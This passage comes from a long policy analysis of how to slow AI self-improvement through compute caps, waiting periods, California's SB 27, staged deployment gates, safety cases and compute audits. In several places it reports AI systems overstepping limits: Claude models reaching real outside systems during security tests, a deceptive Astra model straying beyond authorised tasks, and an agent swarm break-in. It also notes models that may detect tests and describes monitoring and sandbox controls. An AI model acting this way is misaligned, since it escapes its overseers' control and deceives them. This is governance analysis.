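| 1 | 23% | 30 months | 12 months |

In the table, the pace after the cut varies threefold, but the delay varies only twofold. However high the exponent, the delay can't exceed about 12.6 months, because by then the company's total compute has grown by a factor of 64/15, and 15% of it is as much as 64% used to be. The delay therefore depends heavily on how fast computing power grows, and less on the disputed exponent than the range of paces suggests.

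These figures are close to Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year but don't independently support it, because Gan took the scenario's numbers from the AI Futures Project.

A cap on the amount of compute would be far stricter than a cap on the share. Suppose the company had to hold capability research at 15% of the compute it owned on the first day. With an exponent of one half, the 18-month stretch would take more than five years. The equation isn't reliable that far ahead, but the choice between the two kinds of cap probably matters more than the percentage legislators set.

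*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) instead assumes that the length of the tasks AI can complete grows in proportion to the growth of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, so does task length. A single cut in compute would then set progress back without permanently slowing it. But the model rules out an explosion in capability driven by software alone, which is the main thing a cap is meant to prevent.

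A cap also frees compute for other uses. Larsen and Dean's milder example cuts capability research to 19% of compute and raises the share for customers from 19% to 51%, while research with little effect on capabilities gets only 11%. Gan asks whether more safety research should come at the expense of customers or of capability research. Cutting capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs exposure to the dangers at each level and delays the benefits of finishing.

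In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%. Taking compute from customers and spending it on safety early reduces this to 51%. Also allowing a slowdown, through cuts to capability research, improves the result by less than one percentage point. That finding depends on how compute is initially divided and on whether customers can use the compute freed once the research is finished. Gan notes that one leading company spends at least 73% of its compute budget on things other than paying customers. At that level, taking compute from capability research sacrifices less than taking it from customers.

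### Why a short wait can do more than a longer delay

A waiting period makes a company's researchers work with an older model but doesn't limit their compute. At today's pace, a 60-day-old model is only slightly out of date. If progress became ten times as fast, the same model would lag by as much progress as now takes 20 months. A waiting period therefore becomes more restrictive as progress speeds up, whereas a cap on the share of compute becomes less restrictive as the company buys chips.

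A waiting period also sets a minimum length for each cycle of AI improving AI, and Ord identified cycle length as the likely limit on an explosion. In Solomonoff's toy model, where each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the last, the first ten doublings take four years and the tenth takes about a day and a half. With a two-month wait before each new generation can start work, the same ten take five years and eight months, and no later doubling can take less than two months. The toy model exaggerates the delay because its researchers stop work while they wait, whereas real researchers would carry on with the previous AI model.

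The AI Futures Project has estimated the effects with a much fuller simulation, the AI Futures Model. In that model, capability depends on training compute and software efficiency. Experiments, people and AI systems all help improve the software, and each improvement is harder to find than the last. The forecasters are unsure of most inputs, so they run the simulation many times with different values. They estimate one important input, how much software progress depends on compute for experiments, by asking AI researchers for their opinion.

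*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports median delays for both AI that can fully automate AI research and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. The table also includes Larsen and Dean's figure for a cap.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 15% compute cap from January 2027 | About a year to the intelligence explosion |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period from January 2027 | About 2 months to full research automation; 3.5 to 5 months to white-collar automation |
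| 14-day waiting period throughout | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |

The results for waiting periods are the middle of wide ranges and assume the rule covers every small improvement to a model. All four estimates come from one group, whose members expect full research automation soon and want to slow it down. Mistakes in their assumptions would affect every row, so the ranking is probably more reliable than any single number.

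In the simulation, postponing a pretraining run by six weeks delays progress by only two or three days. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of text. While the run is on hold, researchers keep running experiments with help from existing models, and engineers can keep improving those models with further training. When the run starts, it uses any better methods found in the meantime, which makes up for most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the simulation slightly underestimates the delay. The delay would certainly be longer if the next advance depended on something that only a new pretraining run could provide.

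The 14-day wait has a larger effect, despite being a third as long, because it applies to every new model and prevents that model from speeding up the research that leads to its successor.

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge caps to be about as good as waiting periods and freezes, or slightly better. They would ideally combine them, since a cap slows research at once and the others have more effect later. They also think the contest is close enough that campaigners should push for whichever is politically easier.

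### Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's trial

Much of the recent interest in waiting periods comes from two essays by Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the Hugging Face break-in made him worry that within six to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the whole internet.

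He saw little point in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of powerful ones. Current models are much more informative, so he thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments.

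In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation:

- **Risk assessment:** companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing:** government agencies, or organisations that they license, test frontier models.
- **Embedded evaluators:** every frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have.
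- **A speed limit:** the law prevents full recursive self-improvement.
- **Pacing the frontier:** development slows down enough for safety work to keep up.

Amodei proposes a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen this period substantially. He sees this as a way to prevent full recursive self-improvement without banning mundane uses of AI, such as writing code to filter data, which Anthropic has relied on for years.

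The word "significantly" could create a loophole. A company might release ten small updates, each too minor to trigger the waiting period, and end up with a much better model without ever having to wait. Lifland's estimates assume that this does not happen.

Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day waiting period, which is between a sixth and a quarter of the length Amodei recommends for the law. Lifland thinks it is worth having, partly as practice, but eventually wants a period longer than 90 days. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an agreement with China.

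Anthropic also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls this "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may well set Anthropic back in that race, even if it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Its main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy the model. The delay could therefore be worthwhile despite its small effect on timing, but that effect is too small to treat it as a speed limit.

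Amodei still describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland disagrees and would pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate. For pacing development, Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety, whereas Lifland prefers compute caps. Amodei's approach depends on the safety cases used in staged deployment.

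### California's SB 27

California State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, SB 27, on 7 December 2026. The state's attorney general is among its sponsors, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Other lawmakers went further the same day by proposing a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

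*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a bill that combines a compute cap with a waiting period, both starting on 1 April 2027. The rules cover any developer that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months and has trained at least one model with more than $10^{25}$ operations. The cap limits the share of a developer's compute that can go to frontier research, including training, experiments and AI agents. The bill leaves both the percentage and the length of the wait blank for now.

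The waiting period runs from the developer's last change to the model's weights. Until it ends, the developer may train the model further, test it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security. The developer may not use the model to automate frontier research or use the model's output to make material improvements to how it builds frontier models. The rule covers small updates because every change to the weights restarts the waiting period.

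From July 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services could limit the rate of AI progress in other ways, or require companies to devote a minimum share of their compute to safety. Fines could reach the greater of $1 million per violation per day or an unspecified percentage of the company's worldwide revenue.

Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but they found several ways around it. The most serious is the exemption for models trained with fewer than $10^{25}$ operations. A company might do its research with a new model just below that threshold, and they think such a model could already outperform the older, larger models that the company could use after waiting several months.

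At the rate Chan and colleagues report, training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, so it improves by a factor of about 1.6 in three months. This would not be enough for a small new model to overtake an older one trained with ten times as much computing. But small models can also learn from the output of larger ones, and efficiency may be improving faster now, so the exemption is still a weakness.

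Outsourcing looks harder to prevent. A startup could buy access to a large developer's newest model, use it for AI research without waiting, and sell the results back. The compute the startup used would not count towards the developer's cap.

The bill may also come too late. Kokotajlo's median estimate for full research automation is May 2027, a month after the limits would begin, and his colleagues' estimates fall later in the year. Lifland and colleagues say that, "quite optimistically", the bill might gain a year or so.

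Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses SB 27 despite worrying that officials could apply it badly, and admits that he would not have supported such a bill a year ago. He reports that roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, supports parts of the bill but has doubts about capping capability research at a percentage of a company's compute. One drawback of a percentage cap is that it allows the company with the most chips to do the most capability research, and any company can raise its limit by buying chips and renting most of them to customers.

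### Separating capability work from safety work

Caps, minimum shares and waiting periods all require distinguishing research that makes AI more capable from research that makes it safer, but the same project often does both. For example, a model that follows instructions more reliably is safer but also more useful for AI research.

Larsen and Dean count anything that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also improves safety, and they concede that the term is hard to define crisply. Their rule makes capability research hard to disguise as safety work, but it also forces useful safety projects that improve capabilities to compete with capability projects for the same 15%. A company under commercial pressure would probably drop such projects first. Making safety research public instead would avoid some of these judgements, but every rival could then use any capability advance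 in the published work. Research on how models evade monitoring might also be dangerous to publish, and someone would have to decide on the exceptions.

Misclassified research could substantially shorten the delay a cap provides. Suppose a company with a 15% cap used another 10% of its compute for capability work that it passed off as safety research. With an exponent of one half, the delay in the earlier example would shrink from nine months to less than six. Auditors would have to catch this. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that even a waiting period needs checks on compute, since a company could otherwise use the forbidden model on unmonitored chips.

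Wrongly labeling a project as safety research is less of a problem under a waiting period than under a cap. Under a waiting period, the company gets to use the newest model on that project a few months early, while under a cap it gains extra compute for as long as nobody notices.

### Stored-up progress

A limit might let potential progress build up until the limit ends. Chips would keep accumulating while it was in force, and researchers short of compute might work harder to find efficient methods. If the limit then ended, they could apply those methods to a much larger stock of chips.

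According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, restrictions on training compute lead to rapid progress later only if someone suddenly lifts or evades the restriction and progress can then catch up with where it would have been. Both could happen with a cap. If the company raised the share from 15% back to 64% overnight, the pace of research would double, on the square-root assumption, and the models would already be more capable than when the cap began. Raising the share by a few points each month would be safer.

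A full pause is more exposed to this problem, especially if it comes too early. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that nobody can predict exactly when extra time will be most valuable, and that stopping and restarting before then might leave less time when it matters. It recommends adjustable limits, such as a cap that rises at a controllable rate. The proposal combines a hard cap on research compute, a tax that rises as a company approaches that cap, and a limit on the size of any single training run.

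Waiting periods create only a small backlog of models. Each new model becomes available for research when its own wait ends, so abolishing a 60-day rule would release at most 60 days' worth of models at once. Waiting periods are clearly better than a pause or a cap in this respect, and a government that doubted it could end a restriction gradually would have good reason to prefer them.

### Whether intelligence is the right thing to limit

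Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that governments should worry less about how intelligent AI systems are and more about what they know and are permitted to do. Even a highly intelligent system has to test its ideas, and its intelligence does not make a cell culture grow faster. Luuk simulated agents searching for improvements by trial and error. Even an agent that always chose the best available test needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as they are in the physical world, compared with 9.4 when they were fast.

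This is a good argument against expecting an intelligence explosion to transform medicine or manufacturing within weeks. It is much less persuasive about AI research, where most experiments are computer programs. Luuk accepts that these bottlenecks are weaker for purely digital work.

The simulations also offer some support for waiting periods. When Luuk made the agents wait for authorisation at certain steps of digital work, a superintelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The superintelligent agent wasted little time on bad ideas, so the compulsory waits took up a much larger share of its schedule. A waiting period for new models is the same kind of delay. The simulation is very simple and does not include agents that improve themselves, but its result fits the reasoning that a fixed wait slows the fastest progress most.

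### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects to letting the AI industry regulate itself. He argues that the proposals in Amodei's first essay all benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race at the time, and that the company can revise them whenever they become inconvenient. Banks accept supervisors in their offices because governments require it, and Karpf doubts that evaluators can restrain a company that has invited them in.

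Anthropic has already dropped one promise to pause training, which gives him some support. The 14-day trial has the same weakness, because Anthropic chose its length, decides which models it covers, and can end it if it turns out to be expensive.

The second essay addresses part of this criticism. It proposes a law requiring a much longer wait than Anthropic has adopted, an agency that could extend the wait, and government power to block internal training as well as public releases. Anthropic could not revise such a law. SB 27 goes further by adding a compute cap, which was not Amodei's preferred approach. Mowshowitz expects some people to call the California bills a gift to the biggest companies, but points out that the important restrictions apply only to frontier developers and would put them at a disadvantage.

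Companies could still influence a law by shaping its definitions, and they know far more than legislators about where a rule would be easy to avoid. But a voluntary trial can provide evidence that legislators lack about how a waiting period affects a working research team. Anthropic could make its trial much more useful by publishing how often staff asked for exceptions, which projects they reclassified as safety work, and how much the wait slowed them down.

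## Putting new models into use in stages

Under staged deployment, a new model must pass a test, or gate, each time before the developer expands its use. Failures should then happen while few people rely on the model and the developer can still withdraw it. The timing of each expansion depends on evidence, whereas a waiting period delays every new model by the same amount, whatever anyone learns in the meantime.

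### From training to general release

A cautious developer would take a new model through six stages. The last column gives a reasonable minimum for each gate.

| Stage | What the developer learns | What it can still undo | Evidence for opening the next gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | How fast abilities grow, and early signs of misbehaviour | Almost everything, if the model stays contained | Simulated attacks fail to breach the isolation, and the off switch works |
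| Isolated testing | What the model can do without safeguards | Almost everything, on the same condition | Tests of ability and alignment, and a search of the logs for break-outs |
| Limited staff use | How the model behaves on long, untidy tasks | Access, and any changes that staff have logged | Weeks of monitored use, with an explanation for every serious failure |
| Use in AI research | How much it speeds up research, and how reliable its research is | Access, but not easily its influence on later models | People have checked its changes to the next model's training and tests |
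| Selected outside users | How outsiders use and misuse it | Access, but not what users have learned | Safeguards have withstood attack, and defenders have fixed the worst flaws it found |
| General release | Effects on millions of users | Access through the company's servers, but not published weights | No further gate, but continued monitoring |

Isolated testing is riskier than it sounds because developers often reduce a model's safeguards during security tests to see everything it can do. A leak at this stage therefore lets out the most dangerous version. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that the models behind the Hugging Face break-in were running with reduced safeguards. Anthropic has also had four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation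 without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

Anthropic was also slow to discover the incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a July search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them. The search missed a batch of transcripts that turned up in August and contained the fourth incident, from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. A developer should therefore have to show that a test was isolated before anyone relies on its result.

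It is also hard to establish an upper limit on a model's abilities through testing. In a quick evaluation before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and it solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. METR thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The task results alone could not establish this, so METR also relied on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

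Limited use by a company's own staff can reveal what tests miss, as it did with OpenAI's model for very long tasks. Because so few people have access at this stage, the company can easily suspend the model.

Using a model for AI research should have its own gate because the effects are much harder to undo than those of other uses. A developer can revoke a model's access in minutes, but if the model has already written training data, changed the code that trains its successor and designed the successor's tests, the developer would also have to find and redo all of that work, perhaps across several generations of models.

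*How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) proposes a strict version of this gate. The research model would work in a sandbox and could act only through a gateway, ordinary software that records each action and can stop it. Routine work would run at full speed. Changes that are hard to reverse, such as a new training process for the next model, would need a written case and a person's approval. A monitoring model from a different AI company would have to approve everything non-routine, and a person would have to approve the creation of each successor.

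Ginns and colleagues tried this design against five hypothetical incidents, and it stopped three of them before they took effect. That is a modest result for such an elaborate system, which also requires a company to let another company's model watch its research. Requiring a person to approve each successor is the most valuable part and the easiest to adopt separately. Like a waiting period, it sets a minimum length for each turn of the feedback loop, provided the person takes the time to understand what they are approving.

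Cyber defenders are the obvious first outsiders to receive a model that is good at finding security flaws. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", in which defenders have a useful but possibly temporary advantage. If they get the model some months early, they can repair their systems before attackers have an equally good tool. The developer can cancel a customer's access at this stage, but it cannot take back knowledge of flaws the model has already found.

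### Why gates at release come too late

A company can use one model to develop the next, and that one to develop a third, before it sells any of them, so the feedback loop can run without customers. Suppose progress were ten times as fast as today and a company used each model internally for three months before release. By the time a government tested a model at release, the model would already have contributed to as much progress as now takes two and a half years.

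Companies already have stronger models internally than they have released. In mid-July 2026, Anthropic's most capable model was "Model 2", which it had kept for internal use and which was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. A rule that applied only to released models would not have covered it.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, April 2025) pointed out that the British and American government institutes were testing models only before external deployment and had no way to track what companies were using internally. The paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries, who broadly agreed on two thresholds and four recommendations.

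A company reaches the first threshold when losing its AI agents would hurt its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. If halving the staff would halve the output, this happens once AI more than doubles output. Anthropic is far past that point if its staff's informal estimate of a twelvefold gain is anywhere near right, but may not have reached it if METR's survey, with gains of 1.4 to 2 times, is the better guide. Before the threshold, a developer should:

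- understand the safety-critical details of how it trains and tests its models, without relying on AI systems to judge the evidence unless it has compelling reasons to trust them;
- be able to detect AI agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting an unauthorised training run.

The second threshold is the point at which AI agents could rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities, such as the ability to kill tens of millions of people. "Rapidly" means within about a year, with help from no more than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills, and with less than 100 times the compute that leading developers use for training. Before then, a developer should:

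- promptly tell its home government about any potentially catastrophic risk that accelerated research creates, including risks from models used only internally;
- secure its models and other critical software against theft by well-resourced attackers, by insiders and by the models themselves.

Clymer and colleagues intended the thresholds for communication and did not attach automatic responses to them. They also did not propose a specific way to measure the second threshold, so it cannot serve as a tripwire without further work.

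### What developers have adopted since

Twenty months later, developers have made most progress on the first two recommendations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes a review before internal deployment, automated monitoring of internal use, and sandboxes and filters that can block a model's actions. OpenAI now monitors its research models closely and can halt them centrally. But the missed transcripts at Anthropic and the failed shutdown at OpenAI show that such tools are not always reliable. The details also become harder to understand as AI leads more of the research. Anthropic's report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which is harmless as a second opinion but would be a poor substitute for a person's judgement.

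Disclosure is patchier. The reporting that California and New York require falls short of prompt disclosure to a national government. OpenAI's framework for complying with Californian and European law requires risk assessment for models deployed externally, but only "in some cases" for those used internally. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, has criticised Anthropic for writing a compliance framework with no binding provisions on internal deployment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Amodei's answer that the company needed the flexibility. Flexibility is a fair reason to avoid detailed rules about a new technology, but it hardly explains having no binding rule on internal deployment, the stage where the loop runs.

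Security is probably furthest behind. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) cites press reports that researchers from a security start-up got inside Anthropic's systems this autumn. If a start-up can do that, Anthropic probably can't keep out a determined state.

Clymer and colleagues warned that most such practices take more than two years to prepare. Even a developer that started the day the paper appeared would not finish until after April 2027, about when Kokotajlo expects research to be fully automated.

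### The gates at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, sandboxes contain the model. Before and during internal deployment, the company tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. For external deployment, it adds protection against misuse. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next, and acknowledges that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. This improves on checking models only at release, but the scheme appears to have no separate review between ordinary staff use and AI research. Staff might therefore use a model that is safe enough to summarise documents to develop its successor without further review.

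OpenAI has also shown that it will withhold a model over safety concerns. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it, Reuters reported on 28 September. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

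Models had been delayed before. Not For Private Gain (2026), which campaigns for OpenAI's nonprofit to keep control of the company, cites court testimony by Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board. Kolter said the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. These cases are good evidence that a company under heavy commercial pressure will sometimes hold a product back. They are much weaker evidence of control over the feedback loop, because cancelling a release does not stop staff from using the model to build the next one.

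Anthropic offers its Fable models to the public and restricts its stronger Mythos models to users it chooses. Amodei lists the delay of Mythos among the costly things Anthropic has done for safety. Restricted access is a middle option between full release and none, but it doesn't limit Anthropic's own use of the models.

### How a safety case opens a gate

At each gate, someone has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. In a safety case, the developer has to make a specific claim and support it with an argument that others can examine. The claim might be that staff can use a certain model for AI research for three months without risking a catastrophe. The developer can argue that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that it would not try to, or that safeguards would stop it.

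The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* shows how a safety case fits together, although the report is not a safety case for a single gate. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. One of the section's eight claims is that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Another is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. The second claim is not very reassuring, so the argument depends heavily on the first.

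Anthropic supports the first claim with four lines of evidence: experience with its earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, a review of how it trained the current ones, and tests of their alignment. It says that two of these make hidden misalignment unlikely and the other two make it only "somewhat unlikely". Yet it concludes that hidden misalignment is *very* unlikely, which is reasonable only if the lines of evidence are largely independent. Suppose that each would miss 30% of badly misaligned models. If the misses are independent, all four together miss

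$$0.3^4 \approx 0.8\%.$$

If any model that wrongly passes one test also passes the rest, the tests together still miss 30%. A model that could detect when it was being tested might pass them all this way, and Anthropic warns that its models may detect tests more often than it thinks.

In October, METR published a review of this part of Anthropic's argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk from Anthropic's models in July was low. But they thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because alignment training or safeguards would have prevented a catastrophe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples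 that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

The review was light and based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and no conclusion changed when it reviewed the text, so there is little reason to think it softened the criticism.

An argument that relies on a model's limited abilities weakens as models improve, and this one is already weakening. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that report, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" between its February and August reports. It adds that models now score so highly on the company's best task-based tests of research ability that the tests are no longer informative, which makes further gains harder to measure.

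In the spring, METR agreed with Anthropic's February report that the risk from automated research was very low. It said that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but later evidence, including its own tests, reassured it. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no" and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

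METR twice endorsed Anthropic's conclusion while finding the argument for it inadequate. Deployment would have gone ahead both times under a rule that requires only that reviewers think the risk is low, but not under one that requires an adequate safety case. Whoever writes such a rule has to choose between these standards, and only the second makes a developer produce better evidence.

### Whether safety cases should set the pace

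Westover, writing for the AI Futures Project, argues that governments should not currently rely on safety cases to pace AI development. Under the proposal Westover criticises, a company would have to convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and would have to halt development if the auditors found its safety case unconvincing.

One objection is that danger can arise without a dangerous deployment. A thief could steal a new algorithm from a company that had never deployed a dangerous model. Waiting until a model looks dangerous also leaves very little room for error. And rivals have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, whereas slowing down now requires a sacrifice, which makes the promise credible.

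Westover's more serious objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on loose judgements, and companies would press them to approve. Dangerous development would probably continue with the auditors' approval. Westover would rather have blunt limits for now, such as a ban on using any model less than six months old for AI research.

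The best reply comes from Westover's colleagues. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that their best guess at the ideal system was a limit on risk, enforced by outside assessors. Governments want to reduce risk, and compute caps and waiting periods are only rough substitutes for limiting it directly. A company that switched to a safer but ten times less efficient method would gain nothing under a compute cap, but a risk limit would leave it more room to continue development. A risk limit would also let developers proceed whenever they had a strong safety case, which would give safety researchers more time with capable models. Lifland and colleagues warned, however, that the system would need more preparation and might be hard to run well.

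Their example is a limit of 1% existential risk a month, or about 11% a year. An assessor would have to distinguish 1% from, say, 3%, and METR's reviews suggest that nobody can do this yet. The reply is convincing about where regulation should end up, but Westover is right about the present.

Amodei's proposal avoids part of the first objection because its risk assessments begin with training and also cover security, but it does not solve the problem of judging the evidence. Lifland accepts that officials would make contested judgement calls, but still wants governments to be able to block a model, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

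Some of this dispute is about how hard alignment is. Amodei believes that with the right choices, developers can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this the "operational excellence" theory and thinks that Anthropic's standards are still woefully inadequate. A safety case is a good remedy if most of the danger comes from careless work, because developers have to check things like whether a test network is connected to the internet, but it will not help much if nobody knows how to align much more capable systems. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

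In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks talk of auditing safety cases is premature because companies' claims are too vague to confirm or refute. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that scientists elsewhere can judge both the companies and the investigators. That would mean fewer redactions than Anthropic made to METR's assessment of the company's research speed.

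For now, a company should not take its next step unless it can explain in a safety case why that step is safe. Even then, it should observe speed limits such as waiting periods and compute caps, because the safety case may be wrong in ways that no reviewer can yet detect.

### What holding models back costs

Holding a model back delays whatever good it would have done. Early access for defenders shortens the delay for the organisations selected, but a small hospital that isn't selected has to wait, and may face attackers with comparable tools from another developer. Holding models back also costs the developer revenue, which is one reason to expect pressure on whoever decides when to release them.

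The gap between insiders and everyone else grows too. If a company keeps each model to itself for six months, its staff's lead over the public equals about 11 months of progress at the old rate when progress is 1.9 times as fast, and five years when it is ten times as fast. A hold that seems harmless now could therefore give one company a very large advantage during an explosion. Westover adds that strict rules on deployment give companies a reason to release less and to avoid tests in which a model might misbehave, so the public could think AI is weaker and safer than it is.

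Changing the order of the stages would avoid some of this. Under California's SB 27, for example, the public could get a new model before the company's own automated researchers did. That order suits a model whose main danger is speeding up AI research, but it poorly suits a model like Astra, which is dangerous largely because of what outsiders could do with it.

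## Checking that limits are kept

A rule that delays a company's use of a new model for automated research does little good if nobody can tell whether the company is following it. The company has good reason to start using the model early, and the evidence is in its own data centres. Most proposals for checking therefore begin with compute. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) notes that compute is measurable, that few companies have enough of it to matter, and that outsiders could verify its amount and allocation now or in the near future.

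### What an auditor has to know

| Limit | What the auditor must establish |
|---|---|
| All chips off | The data centres draw almost no power |
| Customer service only | Every running chip serves customers with a permitted model |
| Compute cap or minimum shares | How much compute the company has, and what all of it did |
| Waiting period or freeze | No research job used a restricted model, inside the company or out |
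| Approval before training | No unapproved training run is going on anywhere |
| Required safeguards | The safeguards were on wherever the model ran |

Checking any limit except the one in the first row requires knowing what the chips are doing. Lifland argues that a company could get around nearly all the other limits by breaking them only on computing that auditors can't see. An auditor therefore has to confirm both that the visible chips did what the company reported and that there are no others.

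To check that a company has kept to a waiting period, an auditor needs a list of models and dates, but also has to check that no internal job ran the restricted model. This requires telling internal jobs apart from customers' jobs. A customer might be doing AI research whose results reach the company, or the company might be using a rival's newer model. Rules about safeguards are similarly hard to check, because a company could monitor most of its jobs and switch the monitoring off for a few.

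A rule that forbids all training and allows only inference, which means running existing models, is easier to check than a rule that limits training. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, explains that auditors could re-run a sample of the declared work, but would also need some way to account for undeclared computing. Checking limits on training is harder, but would let some training continue. Lui warns against putting most of the effort into the easier problem. That seems right, since a government that can check only inference has to either ban training or trust companies about it. An inference-only rule would also allow a lot of AI research, because a model that designs experiments for its successor is doing inference.

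### Verified compute disclosure

Larsen and Dean give the most detailed plan for accounting for a company's compute, although they published it quickly and are not very confident in any one detail. Under their plan, the company regularly reports how it used its compute, and an independent auditor checks the report.

The company first logs every job, recording the type of chip, the hours used and who started the job. For research jobs, it also records the code and data, the agent that launched the job, and any further jobs or agents that the job launched. An auditor needs these links to trace experiments back to their purpose, because one AI agent can start hundreds of them. For inference jobs, the company records the model, the number of tokens and whether the output will feed into training.

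The company then converts its different chips to a common unit, such as the equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The conversion ratios can determine whether a company is within its cap. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s and 40,000 newer chips, and counts each newer chip as 2.5 H100s. It has 200,000 units in total, and if it uses 12,000 of the newer chips for capability research, that is 30,000 units, or exactly 15%. If a newer chip is really worth 3.5 H100s, the total is 240,000 units and the research uses 42,000, or 17.5%. Larsen and Dean propose that companies publish their conversion ratios.

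Next, people and AI classifiers sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. The company also estimates how much of its compute was idle. A 15% cap on total compute allows about 16% of the compute in use if 7% is idle, and a chip that the company lists as idle might not be. The published example looks like this:

| Use | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | Experiments, preparing data, training, and inference that supports them |
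| Serving customers | 19% | Inference for paying customers and other outside users |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | Systems that monitor for misuse |
| Other research | 4% | Research with minimal effect on capabilities |
| Idle | 7% | Spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in use |

These shares add up to 98%. The other 2%, which the example shows separately, is apparently customer use whose results the company also trains on. Larsen and Dean seem to count it as capability work in their summary, which gives 66% instead of 64%. A legal cap would have to specify in advance how to classify such overlapping uses.

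The company might publish its figures every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects from outside capability research, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a fraction $p$ of that compute goes to mislabelled projects, the chance that at least one appears among $n$ draws is

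$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If 5% of projects are mislabelled and each report samples 30, the chance of drawing at least one mislabelled project is 79% for one report and above 99% over four. But someone still has to recognise that the project is mislabelled from a description the company writes.

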